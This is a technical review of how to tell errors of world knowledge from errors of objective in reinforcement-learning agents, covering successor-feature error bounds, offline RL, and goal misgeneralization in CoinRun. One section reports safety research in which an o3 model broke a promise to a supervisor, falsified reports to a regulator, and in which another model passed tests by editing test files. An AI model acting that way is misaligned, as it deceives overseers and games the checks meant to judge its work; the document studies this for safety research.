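A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no LoCA test of newer agents. The closest experiments use DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, and mostly change the dynamics. In *Mars* (2024), a DreamerV3 agent trained on the survival game Crafter scored an average reward of 11.5 in the original game, 5.3 when the terrain followed different rules, and 1.2 when the rules for terrain, survival and tasks had all changed. The agent was meeting the new rules for the first time, so the scores show how badly it was prepared for them but give little evidence about which part of its knowledge failed.

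Such an agent can recover given time. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that kept training while it drove a small car. The agent took about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to the real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car handled. The paper leaves changes of reward, such as teaching the car to drift on purpose, to future work. Its agent also keeps driving in the changed conditions, whereas an agent in a LoCA test has to work out what a change means for places it can't currently visit.

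*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) comes closer to diagnosis because it tracks a trained DreamerV3 agent's errors in predicting observations separately from its errors in predicting reward. The researchers abruptly altered the simulation while the agent was running. In one task, a walking figure moved normally for the first 480 steps, with small observation errors and no notable reward error. After the change, predictions for some parts of its body no longer matched the measurements, while others, such as the position of the right foot, were hardly affected. The researchers use these errors as a warning to stop the agent, and say the warning is useful even if nobody knows the cause. The two types of error could also help to find the cause, but checking that the reward error can rise by itself would require a test that changes only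 the reward.

### A devaluation experiment for language models

Language models do not normally keep a table of future visits or a list of reward weights, so a tester has to rely on behaviour or on experiments inside the network. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a machine version of outcome devaluation, the procedure that made rats' food pellets worthless. They want to know whether an agent could help explain compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action after they stop wanting its result, but nobody has run the experiment yet.

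In this design, an agent learns by trial and error which responses to which cues earn which outcomes. One copy of the agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test, for the same reason that experimenters withheld food from the rats. If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, there are two possible explanations, and they make different predictions.

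| Explanation | After short and long training | Does the agent know which response earns what? | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak knowledge of outcomes | Keeps responding after both | Poorly | None |
| Strong habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Yes | It stops responding |

Weak knowledge of outcomes corresponds to an error in ψ, while a habit resembles stored values that stay the same when the reward changes. These two explanations omit a third possibility, an error in w. An agent that had not registered that the outcome was now worthless would also keep responding. Experimenters could check for this by letting the agent choose between the outcomes directly, as they did when they offered the rats both foods.

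Silencing part of the network is the most informative step for a language model. The model's training text describes habits and devaluation experiments, so the model might behave habitually because of those descriptions. Silencing changes the network but not the input text, so a difference in behaviour can't come from that text. This step works only if experimenters can find separate pathways for habits and goals, which a language model may not have.

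### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A different experiment changes a model's beliefs about what earns reward. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour is the same as long as the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, separate the two possibilities by making the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what its developers want, then observing which it follows.

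The researchers train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. They train one copy on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the opposite. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, since the copies might otherwise imitate that behaviour. The researchers do not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model may treat them as false or detect that it is being tested.

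Both copies then get a coding task that they can finish only by using a tool they have promised a supervisor not to use. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the results for two stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
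|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. In a second task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early model and large for the late one.

The logic can be written in terms of features and weights, although the model need not store either. Let the features be the approval of the grader and of the leadership, with weights w_G and w_L. Let b be how strongly the model believes the documents, and c everything else that makes breaking the promise attractive. The advantage of breaking it is then c + b(w_G − w_L) for the first copy and c − b(w_G − w_L) for the second. Subtracting one from the other leaves

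2b(w_G − w_L)

and c drops out. This matters because the documents probably changed c as well. Both copies of the early model broke the promise less often than the model had before reading anything, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it more prominent.

The two copies therefore differ in their world knowledge about which action earns whose approval, and the difference in their behaviour is evidence about the objective. This is the reverse of a reward revaluation. But b and the weights are multiplied together, so a later model that only absorbed the documents better would also show a larger gap. Højmark and colleagues considered this and other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounts for the increase. They also note that the gap hardly changed when the documents set the leadership against users, or either of them against an invented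 European law. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives two parties about equal weight will show a gap near zero however well it absorbed the documents.

Tests on models with known leanings give better support. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks with harmless choices of coding style, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly found that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version trained by Redwood Research, another safety group. Redwood had rewarded it for passing tests, and it had learned to pass them by editing the test files. On one of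 the style choices, this version's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before the models reliably used what they had read. In some tasks they seldom recalled it, even when they could repeat it correctly if asked directly. If a new model showed no gap, a tester could not tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or had failed to recall the documents.

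## Measured errors when rewards, data or dynamics shift

Most of the reward-change tests recorded which way an agent went, and few measured the error in its value estimates. Research on zero-shot agents provides both proven upper bounds on loss and measured errors, which compare an actual agent with the correct answer. Researchers often divide these bounds and errors into named parts, but a part's name doesn't necessarily identify the cause of the error.

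### Three named sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues sort the shortcomings of zero-shot agents into three kinds.

- *Inference error* arises when an agent can't fully work out the best policy from what it has learned, for example because it compares only a few stored policies.
- *Reward error* is the misfit between the real reward and the agent's description of it.
- *Approximation error* is inaccuracy in the learned predictions, from too little data or too small a network.

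For successor features with generalised policy improvement, the agent's policy loses at most

(2/(1 − γ)) (φ_max min_i ‖w_r − w_i‖ + ‖r − φ · w_r‖ + ‖w_r‖ max_i ‖ψ_i − ψ̃_i‖)

compared with the best possible policy. Here w_r holds the weights the agent uses for the new reward r, and w_i those of the i-th training task. ψ_i holds the true successor features of the policy for that task, and ψ̃_i the learned ones. The three terms are the inference, reward and approximation errors, in that order. (The paper's appendix leaves the factor 2/(1 − γ) off the last term. It belongs there, as in Barreto and colleagues' guarantee, because a small error in the values can cause the same wrong choice at every step.)

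This bound improves on those from 2016 and 2018, which combine every error in the learned ψ and w into a single ε, by giving a failed regression its own term. But it limits the reward that a policy gives up, which is different from a value error. An agent that evaluates a poor policy perfectly still loses reward, even though it has no value error.

Universal successor features take the weights as an input, so their bound has no inference term:

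(2/(1 − γ)) (‖r − φ · w_r‖ + ‖w_r‖ ‖ψ − ψ̃‖)

where ψ and ψ̃ now describe the best policy for w_r. For forward-backward representations, the bound has no reward term. Its inference error is the factorization defect, the mismatch between the true visits and the product of F and B. Its approximation error is the distance between the learned F and B and a reference pair. The theorem leaves the choice of reference pair open, and Di Ventura and colleagues suggest the pair with the smallest defect. The line between inference and approximation is therefore partly a convention.

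### One reward shift, different terms

Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the terms for a grid of four connected rooms with 104 squares, four moves and γ = 0.95. Moves never fail, and the grid is small enough to compute the best policies and their true successor features exactly. In each task, rewards fade with distance from a goal. The features record which block of squares the agent is in, and the number of blocks ranges from nine large ones to 104 single squares.

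The agent with stored policies kept a separate table for each one. The other two had to generalise with a formula that blends what they learned on the training tasks. Every setting used 50 random seeds. As the number of features grew, the terms changed as follows.

| Term | Stored policies | Universal successor features | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Rises | None, by construction | Falls |
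| Reward | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | None, by construction |
| Approximation | Small | Larger, and rises | Larger, and rises |

With finer blocks, the features can express more rewards, so the reward error disappears. The same few stored policies must then cover a wider range of tasks, which raises the first agent's inference error. The total error was similar for all three.

In another test, the researchers fixed the number of training tasks at four and sorted the runs by the distance between the test task's weights and those of the nearest training task. This distance is the inference error for the agent with stored policies, and it showed up in the approximation error for the other two agents. Although only the reward had changed, the change did not appear as reward error for any of the three agents.

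In the maze with two doors, for example, suppose two agents trained only while the rewards at X, Y and Z were 0, 3 and 5. The reward at X then rises to 10, and both agents learn the new weights perfectly. The first agent has one stored policy, and its row for the left door, (0, 1, 0), is correct for that policy. Neither its predictions nor its weights contain an error, so its loss falls under the bound's term for the distance between the old and new weights, which is 10. The second agent uses universal successor features, so its row for the left door should be (1, 0, 0), which describes the best policy for the new weights. If it still predicts (0, 1, 0), it has an approximation error and underestimates the value of the left door by 7. Both agents know where the doors lead and the reward at every place, but both go right for 5 instead of left for 10.

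Each error term therefore identifies the step at which a method falls short, but the cause depends on the method. Someone who read "approximation error" as "mistaken about the world" would misdiagnose the second agent. The researchers say that the terms localise the effect of a reward shift, which is true in the sense that they show where in the calculation it occurs. They also say that they can't isolate the components completely, because each setting they vary affects several of them.

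Their measured approximation error is closer to a true share of the agent's loss than the term in the bound is. They take the dot product of the error in ψ with w_r, rather than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and report the largest result. They do this because many routes to a goal in a grid are equally short and have the same value but different successor features, so comparing ψ with the successor features of one arbitrary best route would register errors that don't matter. The result resembles the occupancy term at the revolving door, without its sign. But the largest errors of different kinds can occur in different squares, so the reported terms need not add up to that loss.

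### Values that rise as the data get worse

In Four Rooms, the researchers could compute the right answers. Jeen studied forward-backward agents that could learn only from a fixed dataset. In one experiment, agents steered a point through a maze towards various goals. Some learned from data that an exploring agent had collected across much of the maze, and others from poorer data produced by random actions. Jeen also varied the amount of data.

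The predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller or poorer, but the agents' actual returns stayed low on tasks where the maximum return is 1,000.

Jeen isolated the cause in a simpler test by deleting every leftward move from a dataset. Agents were then trained on that dataset to learn separate routes to two goals. After a million learning steps, the ordinary agent could reach neither goal, while a *value-conservative* version, which lowers its values for actions missing from the data, reached both.

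The inflation starts with the learning update, which uses a prediction for the next action the policy would take. If that action is "left", the data contain no leftward move that could correct the prediction. Some of these uncorrected predictions are too high by chance, and a policy that picks the highest value favors those actions. Later updates then spread the error to other states.

The error is in the predictions of future visits, because the agent overvalues actions missing from its data whatever the reward is. It is partly a gap in world knowledge, since the agent has never seen what moving left does. But the conservative agent reached both goals without learning more about moving left, by relying less on predictions that had no data behind them.

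*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen and two colleagues, 2023) describes two repairs, one that restrains the values and one that restrains the predicted dynamics. Both did better than the ordinary agent overall, and their lead grew as the datasets shrank. Because either repair works, a successful repair may reveal little about the original fault.

Jeen also switched some agents to better data partway through training. These agents trained first on 100,000 random steps, then on the full exploration dataset. After 250,000 learning steps, they did no better than agents trained only on the full dataset.

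In another experiment, Jeen added random noise to the observations that a simulated walker received, affecting one part of the agent at a time. The agent misidentified its task when only B received the noisy observations, and misidentified its state when F and the policy received them. In the first case, it pursued the wrong task even though its rewards were correct, because it could not properly tell which states had earned them. By the definitions used here, that is an error of objective, though it was caused by noisy observations. Jeen could identify the faulty part because he had chosen where to add the noise.

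### Changing the dynamics as well

None of the bounds above allows the dynamics to change. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, give dynamics their own weights, p, alongside the reward weights w. For the vacuum cleaner, p could mix two known cases, a doorway with the metal strip and one without it. Action values then have three factors:

Q(s, a) = p · τ(s, a) w

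where τ (tau) is a learned table of predictions that also depends on a trained task's policy and dynamics. A tester can check p against observed moves and w against observed rewards, which is more than ordinary successor features allow.

The separation is incomplete, because a new p corrects only the next move. Later moves still follow the dynamics under which the agent learned τ. One example is the robot that always tries to leave the hall and tosses a coin in the kitchen. When someone removes the strip, inserting the new p changes the robot's value for the hall from 2.5 to −1 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 4, but the correct value is about 3.6. Both sets of weights are right, and the remaining error comes from the outdated dynamics in τ.

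The bound on lost reward gains two terms for this:

(2/(1 − γ)) [φ_max min(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max ‖w‖ max κ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ]

Here z holds the weights of a trained task, and ρ is the largest error in the learned τ. Kappa (κ) bounds how much next-state probabilities differ between the trained and new dynamics, and ranges from 0 to 2. When κ = 0 for every trained task, only the reward and approximation terms remain.

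The minimum and maximum are taken over the trained tasks. The first dynamics term is small if at least one trained task has similar dynamics, but the second is small only if all of them do, because any stored policy might supply the action that looks best. Adding an unsuitable policy to the library can therefore weaken the guarantee.

The bound is a poor guide to the size of the actual loss. Suppose the robot has learned the best policy with the strip in place, its rewards stay the same, and its τ is perfect. Removing the strip makes κ at least 1. With φ_max = 2, ‖w‖ = ‖z‖ = √5 and γ = 0.8, the bound's two dynamics terms total at least 10 × (22.4 + 89.4), or about 1,118. With rewards between −1 and 2, no policy can lose more than 15. This robot loses nothing, because the best policy is still to leave the hall and stay in the kitchen.

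Nikulski and colleagues also show that a change in dynamics can shift the expected reward for an action while w stays the same. If the robot earned its reward for arriving in the kitchen, removing the strip would double the average reward for trying to cross from the hall. A tester who tracked only average rewards could mistake this increase for a change of objective.

Their experiments measured value errors directly in a three-by-four grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slips sideways. In training, moves went as intended 65 or 95 percent of the time, and the step penalty was 0.02 or 0.2. One limited version of the agent trained with fixed dynamics, and another with a fixed step penalty. The researchers then tested all the agents on 620 combinations of slip probability and step penalty, giving every agent the true reward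 weights and the robust agents the true p as well.

| Agent | What varied in training | Mean value error | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Both | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | Both | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust, limited version | Reward only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust, limited version | Dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The universal agent has no input for the new dynamics. Its errors were smallest when moves succeeded slightly less than 80 percent of the time, close to the average of its training conditions. Its ψ apparently reflected dynamics somewhere between those of its two training worlds.

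The last row of the table repeats the lesson of Four Rooms. This agent's errors grew sharply as the step cost moved away from 0.1, the only cost it had trained with. Since it had the correct reward weights, a change of reward had produced errors in its predictions. (The limited versions also trained in two environments instead of four, so the lack of variety may explain part of their errors.)

The agent with the largest value errors ranked second in the quality of its choices. An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally doesn't change which action has the highest value, while even a small error can reverse a close decision. Value error and lost reward therefore rank the agents differently, and anyone diagnosing an agent has to specify which of the two they are explaining.

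### When the true dynamics don't help

One way to test whether bad dynamics cause an error is to supply the correct dynamics. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that store ordinary values and a one-step model. These agents have no successor features, but they learn values by the same recursion that successor-feature agents use to learn ψ.

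The agents start with a fixed dataset and train a model of the dynamics and rewards on it. They use the model to simulate short sequences of steps from states in the dataset, then train their values on both real and simulated steps. The sequences are short because the model's errors build up with each step. Earlier methods also subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, assuming that model errors cause the remaining problems.

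On that theory, a perfect model should help. The researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and rewards and left everything else alone. Scores fell by more than 80 percent on five of nine standard datasets. These are three of the nine:

| Simulated body | Score with learned model | Score with true model |
|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium data | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper, medium data | 106.6 | 17.2 |
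| Walker2d, medium data | 87.7 | 7.2 |

The trouble comes from states that an imagined sequence can reach only on its last step, which Sims and colleagues call *edge-of-reach* states. Suppose each sequence has ten steps, and state D is ten steps from the nearest starting point. The agent uses its value for D to update the value of the state before it. But no sequence continues from D, so the agent never updates D's own value, which is whatever the network happened to produce. If that value is too high, the policy steers the agent towards D, and the error spreads backwards through the updates.

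The size of the values supports this explanation. The rewards in the imagined sequences would have had to be around 100 million to produce such values, but the actual rewards stayed below 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards below 10 can never add up to more than 1,000, whatever the agent believed about the world. The values were therefore a fitting error.

A small experiment confirmed the cause. An agent moved around a flat surface with known dynamics and rewards, in 10-step sequences, although a full run had 30 steps. It learned at first, then began heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states the agent encountered, it learned the task.

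This is much stronger evidence about a cause than any of the bounds, because the researchers changed the suspected part and the problem went away. It also shows why the first replacement, supplying the true dynamics, was misleading. The uncertainty penalty tends to be large far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so it had been accidentally lowering their values. A perfect model has no uncertainty and so no penalty, which means the replacement removed this safeguard along with the model's errors.

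Sims and colleagues' method trains several value estimates and uses the lowest in each update. With the true model, it scored at least 76 on all nine datasets. They caution that the learned models on these benchmarks were already accurate, and that errors in the dynamics could also matter in harder settings.

The rewards here were also correct, so a tester who supplied correct dynamics, still saw bad values and blamed the rewards by elimination would be wrong. The timing of a replacement also matters. In the revolving door example, the tester inserted correct weights into a finished agent and recalculated its value. Sims and colleagues inserted the true model before the agent learned its values, so the agent could still make new errors while learning them.

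### When agents learn their own features

The features in Four Rooms were fixed in advance. Forward-backward agents learn their own, and the guarantee in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* assumes that they have learned an exact pair F and B. According to *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, if the predictions distinguish actions as well as states, an exact pair requires vectors with at least as many entries as there are combinations of state and action. That would be 416 in Four Rooms. With fewer entries, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large value errors.

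A robot vacuum that represents each room with a single number, B, shows why. If B is 1 in both rooms and the data cover them equally, rewards of −2 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen average to z = 0. The robot therefore values everything at 0, although staying in the kitchen is worth 10. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. The theorem establishes that such rewards exist, but not how often an agent will encounter them.

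In Di Ventura and colleagues' scheme, this robot has an inference error, because forward-backward representations have no reward term. A successor-feature robot whose only feature is 1 in both rooms would fail in the same way, since its best weight is 0, but under the same scheme it would have a reward error.

Such a poor feature can also pass the tests of ψ. If the feature is always 1, its discounted sum is always 5, and the Bellman equation holds exactly. This is a particular risk when an agent learns φ and ψ together, as in *TD-JEPA* (2025), which trains the features and the predictions of their future sums with one objective. This should make the features easier to predict, but features can be easy to predict because they leave out something important. Nikulski and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make learned features collapse, and *TD-JEPA* adds measures to stabilise it.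 The agent's guarantee covers only rewards that the learned features can express, so a tester would have to check how well φ · w fits the rewards of each new task, however accurate the predictions are.

For a fixed policy, one can calculate exactly how much an agent loses by leaving features out. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, work with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. They rank pairs of features by strength, σ_i, and write β_i for how much of a given reward lies along the i-th pair. If the agent keeps the first k pairs and computes the immediate reward separately, the typical error in its advantages is

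(γ/(1 − γ)) √(Σ_{i>k} σ_i² β_i²)

With γ = 0.95, dropping one pair with σ = 0.1 causes an error of 0.95 for a reward with β = 0.5 along that pair, and no error for a reward with β = 0. This calculation gives the exact error for a particular reward, whereas most guarantees give only a worst case. It assumes that the agent has learned the remaining features perfectly.

Training can fail even with enough entries. A forward-backward agent's predictions depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* tests this circular dependence in a world with three states and three actions, where the researchers could calculate the true visits and use them in training. After 100,000 training steps, the agent's predictions were still off by about 0.04. Missing data about the world could not explain this error.

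The researchers then removed the circularity with a one-step version, which predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data and improves on that policy once when given a reward. Its errors fell to a ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the one-step agent has an easier target. Its errors are easier to interpret because its predictions are about a stated policy, but a single improvement may not reach the best policy for a new task.

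On larger tasks, the researchers compared returns, averaged here over four tasks for each simulated body.

| Body | TD-JEPA | Forward-backward | One-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 185 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 461 | 246 | 645 |

The one-step version beat the original in eight of ten task groups, including the cheetah and the quadruped. Its accurate predictions may be the reason, but we can't confirm that from the returns. The researchers reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks.

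Sun and colleagues traced poor values in image-based agents mainly to the successor features. They then repaired two parts, training the image encoder to attend to what matters for the dynamics and replacing the policy network with a more flexible one. They measured the return with each repair alone and with both.

| Body | Neither repair | New policy only | New encoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
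| Walker | 231 | 345 | 396 | 439 |
| Quadruped | 305 | 352 | 406 | 485 |

How much each repair adds depends on which comes first, as it did at the revolving door. For the walker, the new encoder adds 165 points if it comes first and 94 if it comes second. For the quadruped, it adds 101 if first and 133 if second. The benefits of the two repairs therefore partly overlap in the walker but reinforce each other in the quadruped, even though the researchers made the same changes to both.

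## A test case: the agent that runs past the coin

An agent can also collect little reward while moving as skilfully as it did in training. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

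They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They add that abilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward function. On that reading, the agent's world knowledge is sound and its objective is wrong. But the agent might also run to the wall because it expects a coin there.

### How often it gets the coin

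The coin earns 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns anything. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated this training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that always moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead may come from dodging monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

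Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a neater control by making the coin invisible. Their agent collected almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it was apparently bumping into coins by accident. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, so the failure isn't peculiar to one design. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than they calculated for an agent that can't see it, so the coin may have had a little influence on that agent.

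### What the critic values

Langosco and colleagues' agent has two parts that share most of their network. The *actor* picks the actions. The *critic* estimates value, and training uses its estimates to judge the actor's choices.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how much each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

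If the agent keeps going right, an end wall without a coin is worth 0, so the critic's value there is too high. The critic may have learned that a coin follows the wall, which is an error of world knowledge, or it may count the wall itself as rewarding, which is an error of objective. Both errors would have produced the same values in training.

Explaining the critic's error doesn't necessarily explain why the agent runs past the coin, because the actor's behavior doesn't always match the critic's values. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value peaked just before the agent reached the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor has its own goal of moving right. Its movement could equally be a habit, which requires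 neither a prediction about coins nor any value placed on reaching the wall.

### Why the training data fit both readings

A regression with two features shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let one feature be 1 on the step when the agent collects the coin, and the other be 1 on the step when it reaches the end wall. In training these are always the same step, and the reward is 10, so the weights only have to satisfy

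w_coin + w_wall = 10

Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 5 and 5 all fit perfectly, so least squares alone doesn't determine which to use. A common way to break the tie is to take the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 5 and 5. Their squares sum to 50, compared with 100 for either of the other pairs. Gradient descent that starts from zero also reaches 5 and 5, because every correction changes both weights equally. The agent then values a coin alone and a wall alone at 5 each, when the true rewards are 10 and 0.

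No architecture can get round this, because the training data contain nothing that favours the right answer. An architecture can only affect which of the wrong or right answers the agent happens to learn. Suppose the wall fills more of the picture, so that its feature is 3 instead of 1. The equation becomes w_coin + 3w_wall = 10, and the smallest weights are 1 and 3. The coin alone is now worth 1 and the wall alone is worth 9. This is closer to what Langosco and colleagues found, since with equal weights the critic's value should have halved when the coin disappeared. (The real critic estimates long-run value from pixels, so the regression illustrates the problem and is not a model of that network.)

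The predictions can be ambiguous in the same way. A network that learns to predict coins can rely on seeing a coin or on seeing the wall, and both work in every training level. A successor-feature agent's mistake could therefore be in ψ, in w, or in both.

### Moving the coin during training

In the regression, one level with the coin away from the wall is enough to fix the coin's weight at 10 and the wall's at 0. Neural networks need more examples, though sometimes not many. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and it could then handle coins anywhere in the level.

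In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare such levels can be before an agent learns the wrong goal. Their agent is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In the version most like CoinRun, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish instead. Ordinary training avoided this when the cheese and the dish were apart in about 1 percent of levels. In another version, where the cheese usually lay in a corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels.

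Rare exceptions have little effect on training because an agent that ignores them loses little reward. If 2 percent of CoinRun levels have the coin elsewhere, an agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.2 of an average reward of 10. Training that stops within 0.2 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which makes the exceptions more common in training. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. However, it required the best possible return for every level, which is seldom known outside simple games.

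*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) has the agent deliberately break spurious correlations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies a CoinRun agent that can ask for help.

None of these remedies reveals what was wrong with the original agent. Training on levels with the coin elsewhere teaches an agent both that coins need not be at walls and that reaching a wall earns no reward, and the original agent could have needed either lesson.

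Armstrong and colleagues came closer to repairing the objective alone. They used their proprietary algorithm, ACE, to produce two candidate reward functions from unrewarded images of 50 test levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. A version that pursued the average of both rewards, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42 percent. This shows that a corrected reward helps an agent learn to get the coin. But the agent also practised on levels where the wall had no coin beside it, so its predictions may have improved as well.

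### Whether critics make predictions

There is some reason to read a critic's output as a prediction. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) that the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the value is the discounted probability of getting it. Their agent's estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. But training pushes the critic to estimate this probability and doesn't guarantee that it does. A critic that gave points for walls would have produced much the same numbers in training.

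Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, argue that a critic can learn the rules of its world. They trained an agent on Crafter with the same algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used, then edited single details of a scene and measured how the critic's value changed. In Crafter, a player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.61 percent of the scenes tested, the value was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. If the critic has learned this rule, a critic's errors could also be errors about rules, such as "coins are next to walls". But a critic that gave points for seeing a diamond and a pickaxe together would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of error the CoinRun critic makes.

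They also found, more suggestively, that the critic's value drops as the agent's inventory fills up, apparently because each achievement is rewarded only once and a full inventory means that few are left. When they swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 89.1 percent of pairs. The agent isn't penalized for carrying wood and stone, so the drop is more naturally read as a prediction that little reward remains than as an objective of avoiding them. The wall in CoinRun could work in the same way, as a sign that reward is near.

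### A test with successor features

A tester could look directly at the predictions of an agent with successor features. Suppose the designers fix the two features in advance, as coins collected and end walls reached. To keep the numbers simple, only the first touch of the wall counts and there is no discounting. The agent stands near an end wall with no coin and keeps going right. It should predict no coins and one wall, with a weight of 10 on coins and 0 on walls, so the true value is 0. Each agent in this table computes a value of 10 instead.

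| Agent's mistake | Coins predicted | Walls predicted | Weight on coins | Weight on walls | Value if coins' weight is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a coin | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts the wall as rewarding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The tester switches off learning, reads the predicted number of coins, sets the coin's weight to zero and recalculates the value. The value falls to 0 if the agent expected reward from a coin, and stays at 10 if it expected reward from the wall. This resembles the devaluation experiments on rats, except that the tester can change the weight directly.

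The regression suggests that we should expect the agent with both mistakes. Its error divides like the error at the revolving door. The wrong prediction alone would cause an error of 10, the wrong weights alone would cause 5, and the interaction is −5. The drop from 10 to 5 in the test therefore doesn't measure either mistake by itself, so a tester should also try the correct weights. With those, this agent's value stays at 10, so its prediction alone is enough to keep the value too high.

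Several things could spoil the test. The most serious problem arises if the agent learns its own features, because nothing in the training levels gives it a reason to represent coins and walls separately. A single feature for "end of the level", with a weight of 10, fits every training level. Setting that weight to zero would reduce the value to 0, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the agent had expected a coin.

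To guard against this, the tester can have the agent touch a wall with no coin and check the predicted reward for that step. If it is 10, the learned reward is wrong, which counts here as an error of objective even if the fault is in the feature map. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows that such mistakes happen. In a small grid world, a learned reward function was supposed to output 1 when the agent covered a goal block, but it also output 1 when the researchers removed the block from the picture.

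The policy must also stay the same, because an agent may stop running to the right once coins are worth nothing. With universal successor features, the tester would have to change only the multiplier.

A separate actor would also be a problem, since the actor in CoinRun went through walls that its critic valued highly. An agent that picks the action with the highest ψ · w avoids this. But such an agent might not run past the coin, so the tester would have to check that it does.

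Even a clear result from the new agent would not settle what was wrong with Langosco and colleagues' agent, whose critic outputs a single number.

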